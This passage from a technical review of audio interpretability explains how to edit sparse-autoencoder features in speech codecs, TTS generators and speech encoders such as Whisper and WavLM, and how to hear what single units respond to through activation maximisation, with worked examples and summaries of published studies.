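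## Can one feature be changed and the difference heard?

Baas and colleagues replaced whole activation vectors, which changed everything about the voice at once. To hear the effect of a single feature, a researcher would need to change only one direction in each vector and compare the resulting speech with speech made from the unedited vectors. Several teams have made edits like this in models that generate audio. The methods needed to do the same for recognisers and self-supervised encoders exist, but nobody seems to have combined them.

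### Scaling a feature

An SAE describes the activation $h$ at one frame as a constant vector $b$, a sum of feature directions, and an error $e$ that it fails to explain:

$$h = b + \sum_j a_j d_j + e$$

Take one feature with value $a$ and direction $d$. Multiplying its value by $m$ and keeping everything else, including the error, gives

$$h' = h + (m-1)\,a\,d$$

With $m=1$ nothing changes, $m=0$ removes the feature, and $m=3$ adds $2ad$. Suppose the "sh" feature has the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the value 3 at a frame where $h = (2, 5, 1)$. Its contribution is $3d = (1.8, 2.4, 0)$:

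| $m$ | Calculation | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 5, 1) − (1.8, 2.4, 0) | (0.2, 2.6, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 5, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 5, 1) + (3.6, 4.8, 0) | (5.6, 9.8, 1) |

After editing every frame, the researcher runs the edited and unedited sequences through the same inverter and vocoder, with the same random seed if either uses one, and plays the results one after the other. The researcher should compare the edited version with the resynthesised original rather than the recording, because the inverter and vocoder change the sound even without an edit. Subtracting one waveform from the other to hear only the difference can mislead, because if the vocoder gives the two versions different phases, the subtraction leaves a loud remainder even where they sound alike.

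Scaling does nothing at frames where the feature is off. Tripling the "sh" feature might strengthen the start of "shoe", but it cannot put a "sh" into "two". For that, one has to add a fixed amount or set the feature to a chosen value. These three edits agree at a frame where the feature is already at 3 but not where it is at 0:

| Edit | Formula | New value where $a=3$ | New value where $a=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
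| Multiply by 3 | $h + 2ad$ | 9 | 0 |
| Add 6 | $h + 6d$ | 9 | 6 |
| Set to 9 | $h + (9-a)d$ | 9 | 9 |

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the additive version in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*. They raise the values of a few chosen features by $\alpha$ and run the SAE's decoder, which is approximately the same as adding $\alpha$ times the sum of those features' directions to the activation. The two differ by the error $e$, which the SAE's output leaves out and which can be large. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) edited a layer where the SAE accounts for 82 per cent of the variance, and they replaced the original activations with the SAE's output. This replacement may change the speech even if no feature is edited, so the fair comparison is with speech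 made from the unedited SAE reconstruction.

### Why not decode the direction by itself?

It would be simpler to give the inverter the direction $d$ alone and listen to the result. This would work if the inverter were a plain weighted sum of its inputs, because the feature would then add the same thing to every spectrogram. Real inverters have many nonlinear layers, and even one is enough to break the idea. Let the loudness of one spectrogram cell be

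$$y = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 4)$$

The original activation in the example gives 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. Removing the "sh" feature takes the sum below zero and silences the cell, so the feature accounts for all 3 units of loudness in this recording. But its contribution alone, (1.8, 2.4, 0), gives only 0.2, and the bare direction gives 0. Both values are low because the rest of the activation supplied most of the input needed to pass the threshold.

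A feature's direction by itself is also unlike anything in the inverter's training data. In Aparin and colleagues' SAEs, about 50 features are active at once and are added to a constant vector, so decoding one direction leaves out the constant and about 49 other features. Training doesn't determine how the inverter handles such an input, so it might produce silence or a buzz, and a speech vocoder might make either sound like a voice.

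Decoders can go wrong with much milder departures than this. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) had to rescale the feature values to a constant overall size during editing to prevent artefacts. In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) edited two features at a time, each by one standard deviation of its usual values. This severely degraded the speech from Higgs TTS 3, one of the six speech generators they studied.

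We hear a feature as the difference between two versions of a recording, and that difference can depend on the recording. Repeating the edit on several voices, with and without background noise, shows which part of the change comes from the feature itself. If the edit adds hiss to every recording, the feature probably represents hiss, but if it adds hiss only to recordings that already had some, the feature may only strengthen what is there.

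### Editing music and codecs

Some models come with a decoder that produces audio, so an edit can be heard directly. An audio autoencoder or neural codec compresses a recording into a short sequence of vectors, and its decoder turns the vectors back into a waveform. A speech generator predicts a sequence of speech tokens from text, and later stages turn the tokens into audio. Whisper's decoder outputs text, so hearing an edit to its encoder requires adding an inverter that turns the encoder's output back into audio.

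Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on the compressed vectors of EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the autoencoder of the song generator DiffRhythm. They used 31 hours of music, singing and drums and tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features. They then divided pitch into 66 bins, and loudness and brightness into 20 each, and trained linear classifiers to predict the bins from the feature values. They measured brightness as the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by energy. The classifiers predicted the right pitch bin 75 to 87 per cent of the time but the right brightness bin only 17 to 46 per cent.

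To move a recording towards a chosen bin, such as the note C5, they added that bin's classifier weights to the feature values, rescaled the result and decoded it. In a four-part chorale encoded with EnCodec, stronger edits changed the intended property more and left the others largely unchanged. They illustrated this with spectrograms and posted the audio, but ran no listening test. Each edit changes every feature to which the classifier gives weight, possibly thousands at once, so the result shows that the SAE's features can be used together to control pitch, which is a weaker result than finding a single feature for C5.

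In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, the first SAE work on accent in codecs, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell American from British speakers using SAE features from EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. They edited no features, so there are no clips to hear, but one result is relevant to editing. For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, a classifier given only the list of active features, without their strengths, lost 7 to 10 points of F1 compared with one trained on the codec's original vectors, while a classifier given only the strengths lost 19 to 39 points. If accent in these codecs depends mostly on which features are active, scaling can make only some of the necessary changes, because it can turn features off but not on.

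In a September follow-up with the same main title, Wang and colleagues did make edits, for gender, age and accent. They added a fifth codec, from the speech generator Qwen3-TTS. Each codec's dictionary was ten times as wide as its vectors, which gave 1,280 to 10,240 features. For each group in a pair, such as women and men, they chose the 30 features that were relatively more frequent in that group than in the other. Wherever a chosen feature was active, they set it to $+\alpha$ if it belonged to the target group and $-\alpha$ if it belonged to the source group. With $\alpha=0$, this is the $m=0$ edit applied to up to 60 features at once.

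Gender changed most. Removing the features was enough to sharply lower a classifier's probability of "female" for women's speech in all five codecs. Editing men's speech in the other direction raised that probability close to 1 at $\alpha=20$ in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen codec. The edits lowered a network's age estimates for older speakers in every codec, but attempts to make younger speakers sound older had erratic results. Accents also shifted, though stronger edits sometimes shifted them less. No people listened to the edited speech, but word error rates generally rose and predicted audio quality fell, often most where the trait had shifted most.

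The lack of listeners matters particularly for age. Passing young adults' speech through EnCodec without any edit raised their average estimated age from 27.8 to 36.7. The estimate evidently responds to compression damage, so when an edit in SpeechTokenizer raises young speakers' estimated age to 52, some of the increase may come from damage too. Editing random features as a control should expose this, but Wang and colleagues ran that control only on Mimi, where it was weak. Mimi's SAE has 5,120 features with 52 active at a time, so a random set of 30 contains on average 0.3 active features per frame. The method edits only active features, so it would have left most frames unchanged. Random features that are active as often as the chosen ones would make a fairer comparison.

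### Laughter, pitch and speed in speech generators

Koriagin and colleagues worked on CosyVoice3, whose language model produces 25 speech tokens a second. Their dictionary has 16,384 features, 50 of them active at a time. They labelled features automatically from text and one-second clips, and found some for laughter, breaths, stuttering and individual sounds such as "k" and "ing". Then they changed three features, one at a time, in speech generated from 40 voices and 10 texts:

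| Feature | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Speaker's gender | Probability of a male voice 0.629 | 0.944 in one direction, 0.063 in the other |
| Speech rate | 3.96 seconds of voiced sound | 10.57 seconds or 2.75 seconds |

These are large effects for single features, but the team picked the strongest candidates by generating edited samples and scoring them, so the results are weak evidence about an average feature. The edit adds as much as 60 times a "scale" for the feature. If that scale is the typical value when the feature is active, the edit goes far beyond anything in ordinary speech. If it is an average that includes the many positions where the feature is zero, the edit may be modest. Koriagin and colleagues state that the edits preserve the words but give no error rate, and they evaluated the edits with classifiers and timing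 measurements instead of listeners. They did not edit the features for "k" or "ing", which would have been the published test most similar to the "sh" example.

Du and colleagues studied emotion in IndexTTS2, using a dictionary of 4,096 features with 32 active at a time. Increasing a single emotion-related feature in neutral speech raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and the energy slightly, but did not significantly change the duration. When they varied the strength of the edit from −60 to +60, the sound generally became duller at negative values and brighter at positive ones. This graded response is better evidence than a single extreme setting would be, because damage to the audio alone would be unlikely to have opposite effects at negative and positive strengths.

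One feature was not enough to convey an emotion, so the researchers combined six that were active more often in, for example, angry speech than in neutral speech with the same text and voice. Word error rates stayed low, between 0.3 and 2.2 per cent. Twenty people rated how well the edited speech conveyed the intended emotion on a scale from 0 to 5, giving these edits an average of 3.22, compared with 1.82 for edits to six random features. Naturalness scores were closer, at 3.49 for the emotion edits and 3.22 for the random ones.

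An automatic measure of emotion showed a much less clear difference. For anger, it scored the chosen features at 0.912 and the random ones at 0.892. The human ratings cover all the target emotions, not just anger, so the two comparisons do not match exactly. Even so, a study that relied on the automatic score could have missed a difference that was obvious to people.

Diwan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 55 targets, such as high pitch or low loudness, in six speech generators. For each target they selected the two features that differed most between recordings with and without the property, from a dictionary of 4,096 in the main layer of Qwen3-TTS, and added both features' directions during generation. In Qwen3-TTS, edits to loudness, noise, pitch and brightness worked well. Edits to accent and emotion mostly had small effects, and results for timing were mixed. The edits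 raised error rates and lowered predicted naturalness. They also changed properties that should have stayed the same, but in Qwen3-TTS and the two Fish models these side effects were smaller than with directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

For anyone choosing a feature to edit, the study's most useful result is that how well two features predicted a property had little to do with how well they controlled it. The correlation across the 55 targets was about 0.2 in Qwen3-TTS and close to zero in the Fish models. Two features predicted duration well, for instance, but editing them barely changed it. People took part in this study too, but they checked automatic labels against unedited clips. The best-supported labels matched 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

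| Study | Features changed at once | Effect on the words | Did people rate the edited audio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paek and colleagues | Potentially the whole dictionary | Not measured (music) | No |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | Up to 60 | Error rate generally rises | No |
| Koriagin and colleagues | 1 | Reported as preserved, without a figure | No |
| Du and colleagues | 1 or 6 | Error rate of 0.3 to 2.2 per cent with 6 | Yes, 20 people, with 6 |
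| Diwan and colleagues | 2 | Error rate rises | No |

In a speech generator, unlike a codec, each new token depends on the ones before it, so an edit affects the speech directly and again through the tokens it has already changed. In Qwen3-TTS, Diwan and colleagues found that a constant edit could make the pitch climb steadily through a sentence, and they had to fade the edit out over the sentence's expected length. A listener might think the feature stood for rising intonation, when it stood for high pitch and the rise came from applying the edit repeatedly.

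Setting a value instead of adding to it avoids much of this. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, found a direction for speaking rate without an SAE, by comparing activations for the same recordings slowed down and sped up. They then either added a fixed amount of this direction $v$ at every step or moved the activation to a fixed position along it:

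$$h' = h + (s^{*} - s)\,v$$

where $s$ is the current position and $s^{*}$ the target. The correction shrinks to zero once the speech is slow enough. At a strong slow setting in Qwen3-TTS, adding left 92 per cent of sentences running on without ever finishing, with a word error rate of 86 per cent. Moving to the same target gave 9 per cent errors and no runaway sentences, compared with 7 per cent errors for unedited speech. At milder settings, neither rule was consistently better.

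Verdini and colleagues also played the edited speech to 36 listeners, paired with ordinary speech stretched or compressed to the same speed. The listeners preferred the edited speech in 48 per cent of comparisons and the stretched or compressed speech in 41 per cent, and heard no difference in the rest. An edit inside the model can therefore sound as natural as standard audio processing, at least for speed edits of moderate strength.

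### What is missing for Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM

No published study appears to resynthesise speech after changing a single SAE feature in any of these three encoders. Researchers have edited Whisper's features, but they assessed the effects from its text output. Sadov's tool can make a "th" disappear from a transcript. Aparin and colleagues cut Whisper's false detections of speech by 70 per cent with a negligible increase in word errors. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach against invented transcripts.

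The closest work with audible results uses principal components instead of SAE features. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged WavLM-Large's layer-6 activations over each utterance and looked for the main directions of variation. The first direction correlates with average pitch and gender, the second with loudness and speaking rate, and some later ones with details such as individual vocal tract resonances. They then tested the directions in synthesised speech. The team's second paper, *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026), splits WavLM's activations into a part that changes over time and a part that stays fixed for the speaker. Changing individual dimensions of either part gave targeted control over properties such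 as pitch and loudness.

This makes it plausible that an SAE edit in WavLM would be audible, but the case is weaker for consonants. Pitch and gender affect a whole utterance and account for much of the variation between speakers, so changes to them are easy to produce and notice, but a "sh" lasts perhaps a tenth of a second, or five frames.

The existing SAEs and inverters are mostly for different encoders. Aparin and colleagues' SAEs are for Whisper and HuBERT, while the inverters from Baas and colleagues and from Sadok and Alameda-Pineda work on WavLM or wav2vec 2.0. Zhang and colleagues did invert Whisper's last layer, but with the ordinary encoder the speech was so poor that a small change to one consonant could easily go unnoticed. The quickest solution is probably to train an SAE on layer 6 of WavLM-Large, which already has a good vocoder. This should be feasible with modest hardware,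 since Du and colleagues trained theirs on a single GPU and used most of the compute to collect activations.

A first attempt may well produce no audible change, even if the feature does represent the sound. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 19 to 27 per cent of features to erase a concept from the SAE's representation, so other features may still carry plenty of evidence for the sound after one is removed. An inverter that processes the whole utterance may also fill the consonant back in. Raising the feature as well as removing it, and using an inverter that works on one frame at a time, would help to rule out these explanations.

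### Does the change come from the decoder or the encoder?

An audible change shows what the decoder does with a feature's direction, which may have little to do with what the encoder uses the feature for. This is less of a problem for a codec, because its encoder exists only to supply its decoder, and designers usually train the two together. If raising a feature makes the decoded voice deeper, that is close to what the feature is for. The same is true of a speech generator, provided that the edit stays within the range of values the model normally produces.

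The objection is much stronger for Whisper. The inverter would be trained afterwards, on a task Whisper was never trained to do, and would use anything in the activations that helps predict a spectrogram. Suppose one direction in a layer carries the speaker's pitch, but Whisper's text decoder ignores it. Increasing the activation along that direction would still make the inverter produce a higher voice. This would show that the direction carries pitch, but not that Whisper relies on pitch to transcribe speech.

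Verdini and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can encode information in a layer without using it there. In all three speech generators they tested, a simple classifier could tell slow speech from fast speech almost perfectly at nearly every layer. Yet editing the speaking rate had almost no effect in the early layers, worked best near the middle and had less effect again towards the end. An inverter attached to an early layer could presumably have made the change in speed audible, even though the same edit hardly affects the generator's own speech.

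An inverter also learns coincidences in its training recordings. If "sh" often occurred with microphone hiss, the inverter could add hiss whenever the feature goes up, even though the encoder responds only to the consonant. This is harder to spot than the same confusion in top-activating clips, because the two sounds being compared were made by changing only one number.

Running the new audio back through the encoder tests part of the objection. Suppose the "sh" feature peaks at 2.8 in the resynthesised original and at 0.4 in the version with the feature removed. Then the encoder does respond to whatever the inverter took out. If the feature still peaks at 2.7 in the edited version, the audible change was something else that the inverter associates with the direction.

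One can test whether Whisper uses the feature by giving the same edited activations to its text decoder. If the "sh" disappears from the audio and "shoe" becomes "who" in the transcript, the edit has matching effects on the inverter and the recogniser. If only the audio changes, the feature carries information that doesn't affect this transcript, perhaps pitch. If only the transcript changes, the inverter may have filled in the missing sound, or the feature may represent something with no sound of its own, such as which language is being spoken.

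## What does a sound optimised to excite a unit sound like?

Masks, inverters and edits all start from a recording, so much of what the listener hears comes from that recording. Activation maximisation can start from noise instead, and the encoder's gradient determines what the noise turns into. The few people who have tried this on speech models got results ranging from faintly speech-like fragments to chaotic textures. Recognisable words and singing came mostly from a variant that uses a second network, trained on natural sound, to produce part of the result.

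### The climb, step by step

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the image work, credits Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing the method. Let $z_{i,t}(x)$ be the value of the target unit $i$ at frame $t$ for the input $x$, before its layer's nonlinear function.

1. Choose an objective $a(x)$, the number to raise. For one unit at one frame it is $z_{i,t}(x)$. For a whole channel it is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_{i,t}(x)$, the unit's average over all $T$ frames.
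2. Choose a starting point $x_0$, usually random noise.
3. Run the encoder forwards and then backwards to get the gradient, which shows how a small change in each number of $x$ would affect the objective.
4. Take a step up the gradient, after subtracting the gradient of a penalty $R(x)$ on loud or otherwise unnatural inputs:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x_n) - \lambda R(x_n)\big]$$

5. Repeat until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of steps or a target activation.

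Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. A toy unit shows why the last two steps matter. Its input has two cells, and its value is $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The gradient is always (2, 0.5), so with a step size of 0.5 and no penalty, each step adds (1, 0.25) and the input grows for ever. An L2 penalty, here half the sum of squares with $\lambda=1$, makes the climb level off. An L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each cell (here at a rate of 0.6), can also keep a weak cell at zero:

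| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, 0.75) | No limit |
| L2 | (1, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.375) | (1.75, 0.4375) | (2, 0.5) |
| L2 and L1 | (0.7, 0) | (1.05, 0) | (1.225, 0) | (1.4, 0) |

Stopping the first climb after two steps gives exactly the point where the climb with the L2 penalty converges. Using a small number of steps is therefore also a restraint, even when a study lists the number only as a technical detail.

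Maximising $z$, the value before the nonlinear function, also avoids two problems with maximising the output. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, first tried to maximise the final probability of a network that detects singing. The probability reached 0 or 1 within a few steps, where the curve is so flat that the gradient vanishes, so they switched to the value before the last function. With Whisper's GELU, the output rises as the input falls to the left of the dip, so gradient ascent on the output would lower the input there, moving away from whatever the neuron responds to.

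Maximising a whole channel means searching for a sound that excites the unit continuously. This works well for a unit that responds to hum or hiss. But a unit that responds to the start of a sound cannot stay active, so the best input for it may be a series of starts. That could sound like a rattle, even if the unit responds to something ordinary in speech.

### What the steps can change

The numbers in $x$ need not be the waveform. They can be anything from which a differentiable calculation leads to the encoder's input. These are the main choices for two seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second:

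| What the steps change | How many numbers | How it becomes audible | Likely effect on the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform samples | 32,000 | Directly | Fine high-frequency detail, heard as hiss |
| Fourier coefficients divided by frequency | 32,000 | Inverse Fourier transform | Duller and smoother |
| Mel spectrogram in Whisper's format | 16,000 | Through a vocoder | Isolated bright cells, plus vocoder artefacts |
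| Input of a generative model | Often far fewer | Through the generator, and often a vocoder | Resembles the generator's training data |

A vocoder must turn an optimised mel spectrogram into a waveform before anyone can hear it, and this step can undo part of the optimisation. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 9 on the optimised spectrogram but only 4 on the spectrogram computed from the finished waveform. The listener hears a sound that produces an activation of 4. The rest of the activation came from details in the optimised spectrogram that the vocoder smoothed away or that no waveform could produce.

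Parekh and colleagues had a similar problem when explaining a classifier's decisions. The classifier took log-mel spectrograms, but for the audible part of the explanation they used the logarithm of the full magnitudes, which is easier to invert. Activation maximisation can avoid the problem by optimising the waveform, which already contains the phase, and computing the mel spectrogram from it at each step. This works because the mel calculation is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to the waveform.

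### Raw samples: the filters of a speaker-identification network

Few studies have optimised speech waveforms directly. Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues (2022) did so in *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* to learn why speaker-identification classifiers are hard to copy. Their network applies four convolutional layers to about one second of waveform. For each filter (here called a channel), they started from uniform random samples and adjusted them to raise the filter's mean activation. They normalised the gradient and, after every step, clipped the samples to between −1 and 1, which they call key to avoiding divergence.

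Afonja and colleagues also borrowed a technique from image work, enlarging the input during optimisation. They took 100 steps at each of five sizes, each 1.8 times as long as the one before. For a network that takes one second of audio, the sizes are 0.31, 0.56, 1, 1.8 and 3.24 seconds. In images, this settles the coarse shapes first and adds fine detail later, but the effect on a waveform depends on how it is enlarged. Stretching a sound lowers its pitch, so a 1,000 Hz tone found at the first size would fall to 95 Hz by the fifth. Some of the optimised signals contained very low frequencies that seemed to match any filter, and Afonja and colleagues excluded these when they compared two networks. Stretching may be the cause, though they do not suggest this.

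First-layer filters produced simple patterns such as a single frequency band, and fourth-layer filters produced broader, more complex ones. As a check that doesn't depend on the optimisation, the study also measured one first-layer filter's response to pure sine waves and found small spikes at harmonically related frequencies. A single band would presumably sound like a tone or a whistling noise, but the study presents its results as plots and doesn't describe what the fourth layer's patterns sound like.

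### Scaled frequencies: listening to wav2vec 2.0

Zhu and Cangelosi optimised an image's frequency components instead of its pixels. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, credit this technique to a 2017 method called Feature Visualization. In the blog post *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021), an independent experimenter applied it to the base version of wav2vec 2.0. "Audiation" is the post's word for visualisation by ear. To produce the input, the experimenter started with random coefficients in the frequency domain, divided each by its frequency, applied an inverse Fourier transform, and then added a small random time shift and some Gaussian noise.

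Dividing by frequency rules out almost nothing, because a large enough coefficient can still make any component loud. What changes is which sounds the climb reaches first. Let $c_f$ be the coefficient at frequency $f$, let $X_f = c_f/f$ be the resulting component of the sound, and let $g_f$ be the objective's gradient with respect to that component. By the chain rule, the coefficient's gradient is $g_f/f$, so one plain gradient step changes the component by

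$$\Delta X_f = \frac{1}{f}\cdot\eta\,\frac{g_f}{f} = \frac{\eta\,g_f}{f^2}$$

For equal gradients, a component at 4,000 Hz changes a hundred times less than one at 400 Hz. Adam, a common optimiser that evens out step sizes, would reduce the factor to about ten. The imbalance favours vowels and hums, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies, over "sh", whose energy lies at a few kilohertz. Optimising for an "sh" unit might therefore produce a duller sound than the one the unit responds to most.

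The shifts also discourage fine detail. At 16,000 samples a second, a shift of one sample moves an 8,000 Hz component by half a cycle, but a 200 Hz component by only an eightieth of a cycle. A pattern that depends on the exact timing of its highest frequencies will fail after most shifts, so the optimisation favours patterns that still excite the unit when shifted. The added noise similarly discourages patterns fainter than the noise.

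For single units, the experimenter increased one unit's activation at one moment while discouraging activation of its neighbours and encouraging silence at other times. Suppressing the neighbours changes how the result should be interpreted. If a neighbouring unit responds to "s" and the target responds to "sh", the optimisation will avoid whatever the two sounds share and exaggerate the difference. The result may be a sound that nobody makes, even though the unit responds to an ordinary speech sound.

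Sounds optimised for units in the early transformer layers were "faintly speech-like", and the experimenter guessed that they might be phonemes or facets of phonemes. The post also includes clips from the later layers but doesn't describe them. Optimising for whole channels gave "chaotic sounds with some repeating features", some of which seemed eerily or comically human. This is probably the closest precedent for listening to a unit in a large speech encoder. The evidence is thin because it consists of one person's impressions of a few clips, and that person knew they came from a speech model.

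### Spectrograms: units tied to a vowel

Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, started with phonemes and measured how each unit responded to them. Their recogniser has 11 convolutional layers and predicts letters from 128-band mel spectrograms. For each phoneme, they aligned many recordings at the moment that mattered most for the predicted letter, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average over all speech. They also masked out values with little influence on the prediction. The remaining values for unit $n$ give a score $r_n$, which is positive if the unit is more active than usual for that phoneme and negative if it is less active.

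They then optimised one input for the five units with the strongest scores, all at the same moment:

$$a(x) = \sum_{r_n>0} z_n(x) - \sum_{r_n<0} z_n(x)$$

The optimisation used five units because information about a phoneme is spread over several. It started from an almost uniform input of random values with a standard deviation of 0.001, on a normalised scale where zero means average energy, not silence. L1 and L2 penalties kept the input close to that average, with smaller weights for deeper layers, whose units depend on longer stretches of input. The optimisation ran for only 16 steps of Adam at a step size of 0.05. Adam changes a value by roughly the step size at most in each step, so no spectrogram cell could move much further than 0.8, on a scale where real spectrograms have a standard deviation of 1. This rules out the extreme values that longer runs can reach.

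The optimal input for five second-layer units tied to AE, the vowel of "cat", had strong energy around 700 and 1,900 Hz. These are the vowel's typical formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. The average of real AE recordings showed the same two bands. The units were already known to respond to AE, but the match suggests that they respond to the formants rather than to something that merely accompanies the vowel, because the optimisation began from an almost uniform starting point and used no recording. The result applies to the five units together, so a single unit might respond to only one formant.

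For T, the optimal input dropped from high to low energy several times across most frequencies, while a real "t" has only one such drop. Krug and Stober noticed that no single unit peaked twice, and they think the repetition comes from units that detect the same event in different contexts. Five units that each respond to a drop at a slightly different delay would produce this repetition, because one input has to excite them all. The result might sound more like a stutter or a rattle than a consonant.

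Deeper layers gave repetitive patterns that differed from one another but did not look natural. Krug and Stober left these out because they were hard to interpret, adding that stronger penalties might help but could also mislead. The published examples are therefore the ones that looked like speech. They are also pictures, and nobody reports having turned them into sound.

### Searching inside a generative model

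A penalty expresses a simple expectation, such as that natural sounds are not infinitely loud. A generative model can express far more, because it has learned from recordings. If $G$ turns a short code $c$ into a spectrogram, the search changes the code and leaves the generator alone:

$$c_{n+1} = c_n + \eta\,\nabla_c\,a\big(G(c_n)\big)$$

Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, tested how much this adds. Their classifier recognised 35 spoken commands from mel spectrograms with about 83 per cent accuracy. In one version, they optimised the spectrogram directly. In the other, they trained an autoencoder on spectrograms, kept only its decoder, and optimised the compressed code fed to it.

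Each word was optimised from 10,000 random starts. The classifier identified the intended word in 96.8 per cent of the spectrograms optimised directly and 92.1 per cent of those from the decoder. A second classifier with the same design and training settings identified it in 7.6 per cent of the first group and 67.5 per cent of the second, where guessing would give about 3 per cent. Most of the direct results had therefore depended on peculiarities of the first network's weights.

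The decoder had learned from recordings of all the commands but received no information about which one was the target. Its training explains why the results had the structure of speech, with horizontal bands like formants, but the fact that so many became the right word must be due to the gradient. Searching only the decoder's outputs also reached higher activations than searching spectrograms directly, even though the direct search could in principle have found the same spectrograms. The decoder therefore made the optimisation easier as well as making the results more natural.

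The listening results are less impressive. Crowd workers saw the intended word and rated how clear the sound was, from 1 for completely unclear speech to 5. The WaveNet vocoder that made the waveforms limited the ratings to about 4 by itself. With the decoder, 23 of the 35 words averaged more than 1.5, compared with one without it. But 1.5 is only halfway between "bad" and "poor", and Soomro and colleagues had selected only spectrograms that reached the target class. Both classifiers took spectrograms as input, so nobody checked whether the finished sounds still excited the network.

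When the optimisation started from real recordings, the order reversed, with direct optimisation scoring 3.58 and the decoder 2.97. The decoder scored lower because the autoencoder smoothed the speech. Listeners to the direct version presumably heard the original recording with a few cells changed, so starting from a real recording can make a weak method sound good.

Mishra and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, trained on excerpts of pop music. Its generator turns 128 random numbers $z$ into a mel spectrogram of 1.6 seconds. The network under study was the singing detector that Mishra, Sturm and Dixon had earlier examined with inverters, and the objective was

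$$a\big(G(z)\big) + \lambda\log p(z)$$

The generator's input $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, so $\log p(z)$ equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$ plus a constant, and the prior term is an L2 penalty on $z$. The generator needs no retraining for another unit or for another classifier that takes the same kind of spectrogram.

They tried 27 combinations of step size, number of steps and $\lambda$, and ranked them by a measure that does not reward high activation as such. Their reasoning was that unnatural inputs often produce the largest responses, so a good setting should excite the neuron about as much as the best real excerpts do. If the 50 best real excerpts have mean activation $\mu_r$ and variance $v_r$, and 50 generated ones have $\mu_g$ and $v_g$, the measure can be written as

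$$D = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sqrt{v_r}-\sqrt{v_g})^2$$

The best setting took 100 steps of 0.01 and scored 1.65, so its mean activation was within 1.3 of the real one. The worst took 1,000 steps of 0.1 and scored 1,558. It drove activations as high as 78, and its spectrograms were almost empty apart from spots about ten times as intense as anything in real music. Each of the 128 numbers could move by about one standard deviation in the best setting and about a hundred in the worst, which is far outside the range on which the generator was trained. The score depends only on activations, so a hiss that excited the neuron exactly as much as real singing would score perfectly, and only the generator keeps the sound musical.

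With the best setting, raising the neuron's activation gave spectrograms with stronger harmonics, little energy below the range of the voice, and few drum hits. Lowering it gave drum hits and bass. These differences were also audible in informal listening. Because the changes were small, much of each clip was still the random music that the generator had produced at the start. Playing the first and last versions of a clip one after the other would make the neuron's contribution easier to hear.

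In Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening* (2020), 23 people listened to ten such clips. For the five made to raise the neuron's activation, an average of 18 people heard a voice, alone or with instruments. About four heard only instruments, and the spread of the answers implies that most of the instruments-only answers came from a single clip. For the five made to lower the activation, an average of 17 people heard only instruments. On average, people rated the clips "fairly unintelligible", and they hardly agreed on which were clearer. It seems much easier to notice something like singing in a clip than to recognise what one is hearing.

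These generator studies all maximised a network's final outputs, whose meanings were already known from the labels. A hidden unit has no label, so it is harder to tell how much of the optimised sound reflects the unit and how much reflects the generator's prior. Suppose a unit responds to any burst of noise around 3 kHz, whether from a mouth, a tyre or a tap. A generator limited to speech will produce "sh", and the listener will write down "sh". That name describes the most exciting sound the generator can make, but the unit may respond to a much wider range of sounds.

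### Newer priors: codecs and diffusion models

The same search could use the generators that have since surpassed GANs. With a neural codec such as EnCodec, one would optimise the vectors that enter its decoder, without needing a separate vocoder. But a codec is designed to reproduce whatever it receives, including hiss, so it would probably constrain the search less than a generator limited to speech.

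A diffusion model makes a sound by removing noise over many small steps. One could optimise the starting noise, or nudge the sound towards higher activation of the unit at every step. The second option requires an estimate of the finished sound at each step, because a speech encoder may respond very differently to a partly denoised sound than to speech. Published examples of activation maximisation for audio with a diffusion prior are hard to find, so the benefit is still speculative.

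Such a generator may also add qualities of its own to the sound. According to *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026), generative audio models "remain largely unexamined" by interpretability research. Using one as a prior therefore means interpreting one poorly understood network with another. A sensible precaution would be to run the search with two generators trained on different material, such as speech and everyday sounds, and to trust only what both results share.

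### A recipe for a Whisper neuron

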